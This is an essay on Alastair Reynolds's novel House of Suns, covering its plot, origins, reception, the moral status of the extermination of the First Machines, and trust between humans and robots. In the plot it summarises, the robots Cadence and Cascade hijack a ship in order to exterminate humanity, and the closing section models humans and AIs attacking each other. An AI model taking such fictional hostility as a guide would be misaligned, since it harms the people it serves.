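# Alastair Reynolds's House of Suns and the Hidden Extermination of the First Machines

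## The novel, its world and its reception

*House of Suns* is a science fiction novel by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. Gollancz published it in London in April 2008. It is set about six million years from now, when humans and their descendants occupy the whole Milky Way and share it with a civilization of sentient robots, the Machine People. Somebody tries to kill an entire family of clones, and the motive turns out to be an old crime. Long before the Machine People existed, human families destroyed an earlier robot civilization, the First Machines, and then erased all record of it.

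Reynolds was an astronomer with the European Space Agency until 2004. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in *Reynolds, Alastair*, puts him beside Iain M. Banks as perhaps the most successful British author of space opera (adventure fiction on an interstellar scale) of his generation. Much of his fiction obeys the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Shortly before *House of Suns* came out, he said in SFFWorld's *Interview with Alastair Reynolds* that he was 95% confident the rule holds in reality. The novel's society depends on this rule, because a ship needs something like a hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy and so no government can hold the galaxy together for long.

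### The Lines and their galaxy

Civilizations in the book repeatedly rise, collapse and make room for others, a cycle the characters call turnover. Dan Hartland, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, notes that many planets are on their fourth, fifth or sixth society.

The Lines are the main exception. A Line is a family of about a thousand clones of one founder, and each member is called a shatterling. Abigail Gentian, a woman of the 31st century, made 999 clones of herself, some male and some female, gave them her memories and went out into the galaxy among them. They are named after flowering plants, and none of the survivors knows which of them is the original Abigail. In *Author Alastair Reynolds Fields Your Questions* (2010), a reader Q&A on the television writer Joseph Mallozzi's blog, Reynolds declined to say, though he allowed that the narrator Purslane was a good candidate.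 Ludmilla Marcellin, who founded the first Line, gives the reason for the Lines in a passage quoted in Vector's review, *House of Suns*: the galaxy is "too big, too complex, for any one person to apprehend". A thousand copies can each look at a part of it and pool what they find.

Each shatterling travels a separate route around the galaxy in its own ship. One circuit takes Gentian Line about 200,000 years, but the travellers experience little of that time because clocks run slow on a ship close to the speed of light and they spend the long crossings in stasis. After each circuit, the Line gathers for a reunion that lasts a thousand nights. Each member contributes a strand, the recorded memories of the journey, which the others absorb. The novel opens shortly before the 32nd Gentian reunion. Thirty-two circuits of 200,000 years make 6.4 million years, the date given in Publishers Weekly's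 review, *House of Suns*; "six million" is a rounded figure. Suciu, who reviewed the book for the site Fantasy Book Critic, estimates that a shatterling has lived through only some tens of thousands of those years.

This makes the members of a Line peculiar individuals. Purslane once remembers as her own an event that happened to Campion, the other main narrator. The Line guards its common memory strictly and treats it as a grave offence when Campion deletes his strand. It also forbids love affairs between shatterlings, but Campion and Purslane are having one.

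The Lines form a loose alliance, the Commonality. They act toward shorter-lived peoples as something between traders and benevolent gods. Gentian Line specialises in stardams, shells around dying stars that contain the explosions and protect inhabited worlds nearby. One stardam hides a wormhole, a shortcut through space.

Only the Machine People, humanoid robots who live at peace with humanity, come close to the Lines in standing. Suciu dates their rise to about a million years before the main story, which is recent by the book's standards, and says that others respect and somewhat fear them. A third long-lived power, the Vigilance, is a civilization that archives knowledge and does not admit machines.

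The Absence is a black region of sky where the Andromeda galaxy used to be visible, and the Lines cannot explain it. Reynolds told Mallozzi's readers that he had not worried much about the physics but had cared about the causal implications. Gravity still passes through, so Andromeda's small satellite galaxies keep orbiting the unseen galaxy. The darkness is connected to the use of wormholes. In relativity, a faster-than-light shortcut can also carry information into the past, as measured by some observers. A galaxy that shuts itself off from the rest of the universe can use such shortcuts internally without creating a causal contradiction. According to TV Tropes' fan-written guide to *House of Suns*, one of the First Machines suggests at the end that the Boötes Void, a real and nearly empty region of space, may be full of galaxies that have hidden themselves in this way.

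### The plot in order of events

The novel reveals its history backwards, as a detective story does. In the order in which things happen, it runs like this.

Around the year 3000, Abigail Gentian makes her clones and sends them out. Ages later, the Lines encounter the First Machines, robots that grew out of human technology. The Lines secretly plant a weapon in them as a precaution, but it goes off without an order and destroys the machines' civilization. The Commonality hunts the survivors and erases the evidence, and a secret Line, the House of Suns, keeps the extermination hidden from then on. Some First Machines escape through a wormhole to Andromeda, and a Gentian stardam blocks the route behind them. Much later, the Machine People arise, knowing nothing of this.

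One circuit before the main story, Campion visits the Vigilance and brings home information from which someone studying it closely could infer that the First Machines existed. Galingale, a Gentian shatterling who secretly serves the House of Suns, understands what it implies. At the next reunion, 200,000 years later, the House of Suns ambushes the Line and leaves about fifty of its 800-odd members alive. Campion and Purslane survive because they are late. They are travelling with Hesperus, a robot without memories whom they have freed from captivity.

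The survivors regroup on the planet Neume. Two robot guests there, Cadence and Cascade, have learned of the extermination and hope to join the First Machines in exterminating humanity. They hijack Purslane's ship, with her and Hesperus aboard, because it carries the means to open the stardam. Campion and others chase them for 60,000 light-years. Hesperus defeats the hijackers but cannot change the ship's course. The ship breaks through a blockade, opens the stardam and enters the wormhole.

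In Andromeda, Hesperus gives up his memories and personality to turn his body into a landing craft for Purslane. Campion, the only pursuer left, arrives 18,000 years after them. A glass man, the last First Machine in that galaxy, tells Campion that the First Machines have forgiven the crime and are moving on toward the Boötes Void. The glass man then leads him to Purslane, who is alive in stasis.

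### How Reynolds tells it

The book has eight parts and 41 chapters. Campion and Purslane narrate alternate chapters in the first person, and the chapter headings don't identify the narrator. Each part opens with a chapter in which Abigail describes her childhood, six million years earlier. Her account includes her time inside Palatial, an immersive game whose fairy-tale plot turns out to be a distorted memory of the crime.

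Reynolds developed this arrangement gradually. He told Vaz (2012), who edits the magazine *Something Wicked*, that he first wrote everything from Campion's point of view. He then felt that a book about clones needed more care over viewpoints, so he added Purslane and later Abigail. He thought he could get away with several first-person voices because the speakers were "fundamentally the same person". Late in the writing, he moved one chapter for plot reasons, which broke the alternation, and he had to repair it in a hurry.

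Readers learn about the Machine People only from two shatterling narrators, who do not remember that their own Line helped to destroy an earlier robot people. The Vector review suggests that a narrator from outside the Line would have improved the book. A robot narrator would have varied the tone and also let readers compare a machine's view of the human families with the families' view of themselves.

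### Origin

Reynolds describes the novel's origins in *House Of Suns*, a page on his website. The editor Gardner Dozois invited him to write for the anthology *One Million A.D.*, and he produced "Thousandth Night" (2005), a novella about a group of cloned, immortal star travellers. In 2007, when he needed an idea for a novel, a fan happened to email and ask whether he would ever go back to that universe, which he had not considered. He kept the characters Campion and Purslane, moved the date further into the future and allowed himself to contradict the novella wherever that made a better story.

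Reynolds had the title in his files from the 1980s, and he once sent a story of that name to the British magazine *Interzone*, which did not buy it. He told Mallozzi's readers that the story had nothing to do with the novel, though it was set in the very far future and had robots and wormholes in it. But in the interview with Vaz he said that some of its elements had found their way into the book, and he mentioned that the story's central character was a robot. Either way, he was combining robots and the far future under this title about two decades before he wrote the novel.

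Reynolds also wanted a change of mood. His best-known books, the Revelation Space series, are dark and claustrophobic, and reviewers had begun to call him a miserable writer. He meant House of Suns to be colourful, large in scale and "fundamentally quite optimistic". "Optimistic" is an odd word for a plot that stems from an extermination and has a massacre near its start, but it fits the ending better, where the expected revenge never comes.

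### Reception

The novel was a finalist for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, given to the year's best science fiction novel in Britain. It lost to Ian R. MacLeod's *Song of Time*, as Locus reported in *Ian R. MacLeod Wins Clarke Award* (2009). The other finalists included Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* and Paul McAuley's *The Quiet War*. Locus also put *House of Suns* on its list of recommended novels of 2008.

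Publishers Weekly called the book a fine example of its kind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares its scale with that of Olaf Stapledon's 1930s novels, which cover the whole future of humanity and the cosmos. Suciu thought Reynolds had finally written a novel as good as his short fiction.

Reviewers agreed nearly as widely that the book's main fault is that its narrators sound alike. Hartland called Reynolds a "painter of panoramas par excellence, but at best a confused writer of people", and thought this failure fatal in a book about people discovering who they are. The novelist Adam Roberts, whom the Vector review quotes, was a quarter of the way through before he noticed that there were two narrators. The critic Paul Kincaid could not tell either of them from Abigail, and added that if Reynolds meant the similarity to make a point about clones, he did nothing with it.

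The Vector review partly defends the sameness. Shatterlings share their memories at every reunion, so they have spent six million years developing in parallel, and the Line would have failed at its purpose if they had grown into strangers. This is a fair reading of the premise, and it makes the resemblance between Campion and Purslane easier to believe. It does less to answer Hartland's complaint that every other character's dialogue sounds the same too. The Vector reviewer also doubted that the novel belonged on the Clarke shortlist and classed it as a guilty pleasure.

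Reviewers agreed less about the plot. George Williams, in *The Australian*, found that it started too slowly and meandered, and that neither lead was compelling. Gizmodo's *House Of Suns Is A Flawed Far-Future Thrill Ride* said the story really begins at about page 96 and complained that the characters explain it to one another in the last chapters, although its reviewer had stayed up until three in the morning to finish. Roberts, by contrast, thought that the first 200 pages hurtle by and that the pace slackens in the next hundred.

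Roberts also objected, in the comments beneath the Vector review, that human values have changed radically in five thousand years, yet after millions of years the shatterlings still have the ethics, politics and sexual attitudes of liberal, middle-class Westerners. This matters more than pacing for anyone who wants to learn something about the far future from the book. Another commenter replied that attitudes come and go in cycles, with examples from Greece and Rome, but a cycle would be unlikely to bring back the whole set together. The premise is again the better excuse, since all the shatterlings start from one woman's memories, sleep through most of history and compare notes only with each other. That would explain some conservatism in the Lines, though Roberts's point stands for a novel set so far in the future.

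### AI safety readers, and the sequel

*House of Suns* is about a hidden kill switch in a robot civilization, but there is little sign that it has a following among people who work on the risks of AI. Web searches found no posts about the book on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is for people who try to do good as effectively as possible.

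Members of the second forum do recommend science fiction to each other. A comment on *Some longtermist fiction* says that Stapledon's *Star Maker* got one person thinking about the very long-term future well before they had heard of effective altruism. A reply in the thread *nickmatt's shortform* calls the classics of Isaac Asimov and Cixin Liu almost compulsory. *House of Suns* would suit the same tastes, but that isn't evidence that anyone there took ideas from it. A search can miss a passing mention, and researchers may have read the book without writing about it, but nothing so far justifies a claim that it influenced the field.

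The novel has lasted among ordinary readers. Le Bélial' published a French translation in April 2024, according to BDFI's *La Maison des soleils*, and Reynolds (2026) writes on his blog that a new enthusiasm for his work in France dates from that edition and the French edition of "Thousandth Night".

No sequel had appeared by December 2026. Reynolds told Vaz that he had not written the book as a springboard for another. He told Mallozzi's readers that continuing the story of the Machine People and Gentian Line was "still very much my intention", and gave a working title, *House of Machines*. He supposed that the remaining Gentians would ally with the peaceful part of the Machine People many years later, and thought Hesperus was gone for good. Only one short story has followed, "Belladonna Nights", which Telltale Books' *Belladonna Nights* dates to December 2017. SciFi Mind's *Belladonna Nights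 and Other Stories by Alastair Reynolds* describes it as a story about Campion, another shatterling and a choice about memory at a reunion.

In May 2026 Reynolds was writing a novel about a police investigation in Wales in 2046 and had started a new novella. Orbit will publish his next book, *Merlin's Way*, a separate story about a drifter and his sentient spaceship, on 16 February 2027.

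## The extermination of the First Machines and their moral status

### What the Lines did

The First Machines were already active in the galaxy more than five million years before the main story, but hardly anyone in the book has heard of them. Purslane learns about them from Hesperus while the two hide aboard her hijacked ship. Hesperus knows about them because, when he was repaired on Neume, he merged with the Spirit of the Air. This machine intelligence began as a human named Abraham Valmik, who had met the First Machines himself.

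In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *House of Suns Quotes*, Valmik says that the machines found him and that he was a novelty to them, huge and slow. He had seen clever machines before but knew at once that these were different, human technology with "powers of consciousness and free will". He attributes this to an "alchemy of chaos and complexity", so it seems that nobody designed them to be conscious. TV Tropes describes the machines as curious and benign and says Valmik could not confirm his memories of them until he met Hesperus.

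Reynolds told Mallozzi's readers that a representative of the First Machines had direct dealings with the Lines, so the Lines also knew the machines they were arming themselves against. The plot summaries mention no attack or threat from the machines, but the Lines feared what the machines might do later.

Accounts of the weapon differ. SuperSummary's plot summary of *House of Suns* describes a neural weapon that the Lines secretly implanted in the machines. TV Tropes describes a virus that infected all the robots with a kill switch, which the Lines could trigger from a distance. The two versions are compatible if the virus carried the weapon into the machines' minds. In both, the Lines planted the weapon for use in an emergency, and it went off without an order. If every machine carried it, it would also kill those who had done nothing, and the Lines had prepared to kill a whole people for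 whatever some of its members might do.

In SuperSummary's account, some First Machines escape through the wormhole to Andromeda, so its statement that the accident drove them to extinction is too strong. It is less clear whether the Lines pursued the survivors. Some summaries say the Commonality hunted them down for fear of retribution, while SuperSummary mentions their flight but no hunt. According to TV Tropes, the Lines ignored the robots after the virus activated and instead attacked human civilizations and Lines that might expose the secret. The stardam that Gentian Line put around the wormhole fits any of these versions, because it could both contain fugitives and block avengers.

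### Whether it was genocide

Reynolds himself told Mallozzi's readers that the later events in Abigail's game, Palatial, are a parable about the genocide of the First Machines. Mallozzi (2010), in *July 12 2010 House of Suns by Alastair Reynolds*, also writes of "mass genocide". Both use the word in its everyday sense, the destruction of a people, which is broader than the legal one.

The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948, lists five acts, beginning with killing, that are genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group" as such. The First Machines are not among the groups listed, because the drafters had only human beings in mind. In its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, the UN tribunal for Rwanda took a national group to be people who share a legal bond of common citizenship, with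 rights and duties. A robot civilization that sends out representatives might otherwise meet that description, so the greater difficulty is perhaps that the law does not accept robots as people.

Intent is harder to determine and depends on which act is being judged. When the Lines built the weapon, they intended to be able to destroy the First Machines if a certain condition arose, and that condition never arose. States with nuclear arsenals are in a similar position. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant only if their use involved intent against a group as such. But a nuclear arsenal can have military targets, and other states know that it exists. The Lines hid their weapon inside its victims, and if it infected all of them it could only kill all of them, so this was at least preparation for genocide.

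The accidental release involved no intent to destroy anyone, so under the Convention it was not genocide, however many died. It was closer to manslaughter on an enormous scale. The Lines had put a lethal device into people who knew nothing about it, and they are responsible for the risk even though they did not choose when the release happened. If TV Tropes is right that they then ignored the robots, they also failed to help people they had endangered.

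If the Lines hunted down the survivors so that none could take revenge, they intended to destroy the First Machines as a people, and the Genocide Convention makes no exception for killing out of fear. The strict use of "genocide" therefore depends on the hunt, which is also the step on which the summaries agree least. Without it, the Lines prepared a genocide and then caused the deaths through recklessness. If the hunt happened, the only remaining legal question would be whether the First Machines belong to one of the groups the Convention lists.

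### The risk of a dormant weapon

An accident with a weapon like this becomes nearly certain if one waits long enough, and the Lines live longer than almost anybody. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from the novel. Suppose that a dormant weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of going off by itself in any given year, and that this chance never changes. The probability that it has gone off within *n* years is then

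P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

Over a century, this comes to a chance of about one in ten thousand, which most engineers would accept. The chance rises to about 10% over 100,000 years and 63% over a million years. After five million years, there is less than a 1% chance that the weapon is still dormant.

The novel's opening chapter has a harmless example of the same problem. Campion has just repaired a stardam that his Line offered about a million and a half years earlier to the Centaurs, a people with human torsos and the bodies of horses. One of the engines holding it in place had begun to fail, and light was burning through the gap. Campion assures the Centaurs that the Line fixes what it installs. Unlike the Centaurs, who knew about the stardam and could ask about it, the First Machines did not know they were carrying a weapon, so they could hardly ask anyone to inspect it. In another passage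 reproduced on Goodreads, a character reflects that attrition comes from taking one chance too many after a run of luck that feels like immunity.

Whether planting the weapon was reasonable depends on how much the machines' deaths count. Let *q* be the chance that the machines would eventually attack and destroy humanity. Let *w* be the weight of the machines' deaths compared with human deaths, from 0 if they do not matter to 1 if they matter equally. For simplicity, suppose that the two populations are the same size, that any attack would come at the end of the period, when the machines had outgrown their makers, and that the weapon would certainly stop it. Suppose also that the deaths of attackers do not count, because killing them would be self-defence. The weapon then lowers the expected loss only if *q* is greater than *w* × P.

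| Time the weapon lies dormant | Chance of an accident | Attack risk needed if *w* = 0 | Attack risk needed if *w* = 0.1 | Attack risk needed if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 9.5% | any above zero | 1% | 9.5% |
| 200,000 years (one circuit) | 18% | any above zero | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 years | 63% | any above zero | 6.3% | 63% |

Even the slightest fear justifies the weapon if the machines' deaths do not count. If they count fully, then over a million years the Lines would have to believe that the machines were more likely than not to exterminate humanity. The middle column applies to someone who gives the machines a one-in-ten chance of being sentient. Even that person needs some evidence of danger, and needs more the longer the weapon stays in place.

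The column for *w* = 0 overstates the weapon's value, even from a selfish point of view. Any survivors of an accident would have a reason to hate humanity, so the weapon can create the danger it was supposed to remove. Cadence and Cascade count on this when they set out to find the First Machines.

The First Machines who died may have lost a very long future, since others were still alive in Andromeda millions of years later. Gizmodo notes that new societies in the book tend to die off within half a million years. The loss would be smaller if the First Machines had followed that pattern, but evidently they didn't.

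A defender of the Lines could say that nobody can know *q* in advance, and that once the machines turned hostile it would be too late to plant a weapon. This is a real difficulty, and Reynolds makes it look smaller than it would have been at the time by making the First Machines benign. It shows that some precaution was reasonable, but it is a weaker defence of this one, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. The machines could not change their behaviour in response to it, and the Lines could use it only to kill them.

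### Doctor Meninx and the assumption of sentience

The novel assumes that *w* is well above zero. One of Mallozzi's readers asked Reynolds whether the Machine People showed that he expected strong AI, which the reader defined as machines that really are sentient, rather than weak AI, which only seems sentient. Reynolds replied that he had been happy to assume this for the novel, but that it was "not a central belief". He often adopts an idea for one book to see where it takes him, and the trilogy he was writing at the time had weak AI in it. The novel is therefore not evidence that machines can be conscious, and Reynolds did not claim it was.

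One character, Doctor Meninx, disagrees. He is an aquatic scholar whom Campion has to carry to the Vigilance, where he hopes to study its deep archives. He is also a "staunch Disavower", meaning that he denies machines are sentient. Gizmodo says he hates artificial intelligences and does not believe they have souls. TV Tropes summarizes the Disavowers' view as the belief that the Machine People are mindless automatons that imitate sentience. This is a respectable position about machines, and a machine that imitated sentience well enough would be very hard to tell from a sentient one.

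Reynolds does little to make the doctor's views persuasive. Meninx, a guest forced on Campion by his Line as a punishment, is a comic nuisance from the opening chapters, where he swims from a smoke-belching bathing machine and sends a paper harlequin to speak for him. His contempt extends beyond machines, since he calls the Centaurs stinking and ill-mannered after they have gone to some trouble over his swim. He is afraid of Hesperus and hints that he has reason to want him dead. When Meninx dies after his life-support tank fails, suspicion falls on Hesperus, who turns out to be innocent. TV Tropes complains that the book never mentions the death again.

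Reynolds answers Meninx with Hesperus, whom Gizmodo calls the book's most sympathetic and altruistic character. Hesperus draws enemy fire to protect his friends, which makes him hard to see as an automaton. But this proves little, because a machine without feelings could follow a rule to protect its companions, and a cruel machine could be conscious. Valmik's testimony is better evidence within the story, as he was once human and recognised the First Machines as minds. He is still only reporting an impression, though, and Meninx could have said that the machines had fooled him.

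Readers don't always side with the robots either. A commenter on Mallozzi's review admitted feeling a nagging prejudice against the Machine People throughout the book. Reynolds answered that he had been playing with ideas of prejudice, and conceded that he had used Cadence and Cascade to bias readers somewhat against the machines. He didn't mention Meninx, whom he used to bias readers in the other direction.

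The argument the novel does make is about conduct. It presents the machines as persons, then shows a precaution taken against them causing more harm than they ever had. A reader who shares Meninx's view can follow the plot without accepting that the Lines wronged anyone except the people they killed to protect the secret.

### The present debate

Researchers studying real AI systems start by asking whether those systems have moral status, which the novel takes for granted in its machines. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that a being deserves some consideration once there is a realistic chance that it matters morally. By this standard, the Lines would owe the First Machines some consideration even if Meninx were probably right. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and described Claude's moral status as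 deeply uncertain in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller and colleagues at the research group Rethink Priorities combined evidence under several theories of consciousness and found that it counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so a computer could become very intelligent without experiencing anything. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI warned that people will campaign for the rights of systems that only seem conscious, and urged developers not to build such systems.

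These arguments do not carry over easily to the book. The First Machines are plainly persons because Reynolds wrote them that way, but if Seth is right about consciousness, they could not exist as described. The moral status of present AI systems is disputed, and what they say about themselves is poor evidence because they learned to talk from human writing. It is also unclear what would count as killing such a system. A company can switch off a model and keep a copy, whereas the First Machines who died could not be brought back. The novel is more useful for thinking about what people would owe to machines that were certainly conscious than for deciding whether any machine is conscious.

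### Does the book explore the guilt?

The review blog David's Book World doubted that Reynolds explores guilt or torture in enough depth, saying that the plot gets in the way. The complaint is fair for the main story. Purslane hears about the extermination during a chase, and the shatterlings cannot describe it first-hand because they no longer remember their part in it. The survivors of the ambush also torture a prisoner by slowly slicing him into pieces, and the Vector review notes that even those who object most are later ready to use the method.

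The best reply is that the guilt is in the Abigail chapters, which hold the Line's distorted memory of the crime. Reynolds explained one of the distortions to Mallozzi's readers. Abigail did have a little boy as a friend, but the boy she remembers from the game is partly the First Machines' representative. If so, the Line has confused the people it destroyed with a childhood playmate, which is strange and rather sad. Reynolds had worked very hard to cut the book to size, and it amused him that some readers took these chapters for padding.

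More than a year before Reynolds explained the flashbacks, the Vector review read them as false memories that displace a repressed act, so the meaning can be found in the novel without his explanation. Some reviewers missed it. Hartland, in Strange Horizons, quoted the line about suppressed memories finding expression elsewhere but still thought that Abigail's chapters added little. David's Book World thought much the same.

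The story of Abigail's mother strengthens the reply. According to SuperSummary, she created clones for an interplanetary war, and her guilt over them destroyed her mind. She believes that ghosts are after her, and the family house keeps growing to keep them out. A passage on Goodreads describes doors that open onto walls and mirrors meant to confuse her tormentors. She made living beings for her own purposes and spends the rest of her life afraid that they will come back, much as the Lines fear the First Machines. So Reynolds had thought about guilt, and he portrays its effects well, but he says less about what the guilty owe. Gizmodo's reviewer asks how much we owe to the ghosts of the intelligences we have wronged, and the novel hardly addresses this question before the survivors forgive the wrong.

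## Trust between humans and the Machine People

Hardly anyone on either side knows about the extermination of the First Machines, so that knowledge has never tested the million-year peace between humans and the Machine People. Campion, Purslane and the rest of their Line have to decide several times whether to trust a particular robot, usually without knowing important facts.

### Freeing Hesperus

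Campion and Purslane find Hesperus, a golden-skinned envoy of the Machine People, by accident. They visit a ship dealer named Ateshga to replace Campion's ageing ship, and he lures them into a trap. Purslane frees them by proving that they belong to Gentian Line and threatening retaliation. The shatterlings also negotiate the release of Hesperus, who is one of Ateshga's other prisoners.

Their motives are mixed. They are decades late for the reunion and, according to TV Tropes, expect to be excused because returning a lost envoy would put their Line on very good terms with the Machine People. Hesperus has lost most of his memories and needs passage home. He knows little about his rescuers except that they freed him.

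Hesperus can't explain why he has a living human forearm under the golden plating of his left arm. According to SuperSummary, he guesses that it would have helped him get into the Vigilance, which bars machines. TV Tropes treats this as fact and adds that he was going there for information about the First Machines. If so, some of the Machine People already suspected that they had predecessors, and the most trustworthy robot in the book began as a spy. He is honest about not knowing his purpose, but the shatterlings can't verify this.

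When Doctor Meninx dies on the voyage, suspicion falls on Hesperus because the doctor had hinted that he wanted Hesperus dead. Campion also had a possible motive, since he was stuck with a passenger he had never wanted and had failed to deliver. The shatterlings begin to trust Hesperus once he turns out to be innocent, but his innocence of one murder is weak evidence that he is trustworthy.

At the reunion world, a recorded message warns late arrivals that somebody has ambushed the Line and tells them to go to a fallback planet. Campion goes into the debris anyway and finds five survivors holding four of the attackers prisoner. During the rescue, Hesperus draws the fire of a Homunculus weapon, an ancient device that bends spacetime, and the hit fuses his body with wreckage. Barely alive, he tells the others to go to Neume.

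Economists call an act like this a costly signal. It is good evidence of someone's intentions because a person with other intentions would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. A robot who planned to exploit the shatterlings later would gain nothing by dying first. The shatterlings need to know how the robot will behave, and they can judge that without deciding whether he has feelings.

### The vote on Neume

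On Neume, Hesperus can no longer speak or act, so others have to decide for him. Campion and Purslane take him to the Spirit of the Air, a swarm of tiny flying machines in the planet's atmosphere that the local people worship. The two know very little about it. It takes Hesperus completely apart and returns him the next day, reassembled but apparently still lifeless.

Two other Machine People, Cadence and Cascade, are already on the planet as guests of a shatterling named Sainfoin. They examine Hesperus and say that only their people, in Machine Space, can repair him. Betony, the ambitious shatterling who leads the survivors, then arranges a vote to give the two robots *Silver Wings of Morning*, Purslane's ship and the fastest in the fleet.

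The official reasons for the transfer are respectable. The robots might save Hesperus, and they could ask their people to help the Line, which is down to about fifty members. The transfer also punishes Campion for breaking the Line's rules. The survivors have more reason to suspect each other than their guests, because one of their own must have murdered a shatterling named Cyphel by pushing her off a tower balcony.

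They do not know that Cadence and Cascade have been extracting Hesperus's memories at each examination and trying to kill him. They also do not know that the robots want this ship because the device for opening the stardam is hidden aboard. Purslane only discovers the device during the chase.

The survivors mistakenly relied on the two robots for a crucial diagnosis that nobody else, except perhaps the Spirit, could check, even though the robots stood to gain a ship from it. A shatterling with no prejudice against machines could have objected, as one would object to a human doctor who prescribed a treatment and asked for the patient's house. The survivors might have offered a slower ship or sent an escort. Instead, they gave away the ship that would be hardest to catch, which left them little chance of correcting their mistake.

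### The hijacking and Hesperus's sacrifice

Purslane goes aboard the ship to hand over control. Hesperus, whom the robots Cadence and Cascade are supposedly taking home for repair, revives and warns her about them. The Spirit has merged with him, so he now carries both Valmik's mind and his own. Purslane has to decide quickly whether to believe a friend who is now partly someone else. She can judge him by his earlier conduct, and Cadence and Cascade soon confirm his warning by seizing the ship.

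She and Hesperus hide in an old generation ship in the cargo bay. When Cadence breaks in, Hesperus dismembers her, though she damages him badly. He then forces his way into her mind to find out why the hijacked ship is heading for a stardam. According to TV Tropes, he has already disabled her ability to destroy herself. This is uncomfortable because the hijackers had robbed him of his own memories in much the same way.

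The two hijackers want the Machine People and the First Machines to join forces and exterminate humanity. They are deciding this for both civilizations, even though the Machine People don't know the First Machines ever existed and nobody has heard from the First Machines for millions of years.

Hesperus can't turn the ship, but he sends warnings ahead, and Lines and local civilizations respond by mobilizing a blockade, which fails. They are acting on a robot's word, although it helps that he is warning of something they would readily fear.

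In Andromeda, Hesperus gives up what remains of his mind to bring Purslane safely through a crash landing. The Strange Horizons review notes that he renounces his allegiance to his own nation in search of a higher principle. Because he does so where nobody can repay him, the renunciation is even better evidence of his loyalty than the rescue.

### Why everyone expects revenge

The House of Suns and the hijackers, Cadence and Cascade, are enemies, but both assume that because humans nearly wiped out the First Machines, the survivors must want revenge. The House of Suns therefore kills most of Gentian Line to keep anyone from learning of the crime, while Cadence and Cascade expect the survivors to be willing allies. According to TV Tropes, the assumption that the survivors want revenge drives most of the plot. Neither faction has asked a First Machine, and neither can, because the stardam that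 Gentian Line built blocks the route to them.

The premise is plausible, since people who have lost nearly everyone often want revenge. Even survivors who felt no anger might attack humanity as a precaution, because humans had once been ready to kill their whole people and might be again. An apology or punishment of the guilty might satisfy angry survivors, but frightened ones need to be out of reach or too strong to attack.

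In Andromeda, Campion meets a glass man who tells him that the First Machines have forgiven humanity and urges him to build trust between humans and the Machine People. Both factions were therefore wrong about the First Machines. The House of Suns killed more than 800 shatterlings to prevent a war that nobody was planning, while Cadence and Cascade hijacked a ship to recruit the First Machines, who had already left.

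The First Machines are also no longer afraid. They have enclosed a star in a colossal structure and can travel between galaxies, so humans probably can't threaten them. That makes forgiveness easier now than it would have been just after the weapon went off.

### Whether the plot earns the forgiveness

Fantasy Literature's *House of Suns by Alastair Reynolds* calls the ending plausible and moving, and praises it for not being just another massive battle in space. A reader on Mallozzi's blog thought it abrupt and probably a bit too tidy, but fitting. Reynolds replied that he struggles with endings, especially in novels, and that he doesn't like things too neat.

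The forgiveness is a fair solution to the mystery. The First Machines were curious and benign before the extermination, so their lack of interest in vengeance fits what the reader already knows about them. The distance to Andromeda is another clue. It is about 2.5 million light-years, so an avenging fleet could have made the journey without a wormhole in a little over 2.5 million years. The exiles have probably had that long, and no fleet has arrived, although the Absence might have stopped one.

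The forgiveness is much weaker as a moral settlement. No human has confessed to the First Machines, apologized or offered them anything, and Campion has come to look for Purslane rather than to ask for forgiveness. One speaker grants it for a people who have gone away, and none of them can forgive on behalf of the dead. Reynolds also badly needs the First Machines to forgive, because if they had wanted revenge, he would have had to end a book he meant to be optimistic with a war that humanity would probably lose.

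"Forgiveness" may not be the right word either. TV Tropes reports that the First Machines regard revenge as a vice of biological beings. Forgiving someone usually means holding them responsible but giving up one's resentment, and the First Machines may never have felt any. Still, the glass figure goes beyond indifference by helping Campion reach Purslane and advising him about the future. Unlike the First Machines, the Machine People will have to live beside humans, and most of the Machine People have yet to hear what happened.

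The harder reconciliation is therefore still to come when the book ends. Reynolds told Mallozzi's readers that a likely subject for a sequel was an alliance with the "peaceful elements" of the Machine People, which implies that he expected others to be hostile.

### One loyal robot and two hostile ones

Reynolds admits that he does "stack the cards somewhat" with Cadence and Cascade, which makes it hard to take a lesson against prejudice from the plot. A reader who distrusts every robot on sight is wrong about Hesperus but right about Cadence and Cascade, and the shatterlings who trust their guests on Neume lose a ship.

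Three robots are too few to show what share of the Machine People are loyal. Even if they were a random sample, one loyal robot out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. Cadence and Cascade also arrive together and share a plan, so they are closer to one observation than two. And Reynolds chose all three to suit the story, so they aren't a random sample.

Hesperus is also unrepresentative of the Machine People. He has forgotten his people and his mission when he saves the shatterlings at the reunion world, and he is partly human when he saves Purslane in Andromeda. The only two Machine People the reader gets to know with their memories intact want to exterminate humanity. A pessimist could conclude that a robot is safe only after it has forgotten its origins. The million years of peace are better evidence against this than Hesperus's actions because they involve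 a whole civilization, but they only show how robots behave when they don't know about the crime.

Hesperus deserves trust and the hijackers do not, which is enough to refute any sweeping claim about whether machines in the novel can be trusted. The same goes for humans. Galingale betrayed the Line to the House of Suns even though he had Abigail's childhood memories and had taken part in the Line's exchange of memories for millions of years. His likeness to the other shatterlings did not guarantee his loyalty. They would have done better to judge each person by what that person had given up for others and stood to gain by lying.

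### Legal rights and shutdown rules

Humans and machines could also fight without either side wanting revenge. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and capable AIs with conflicting goals as two players, each of whom can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

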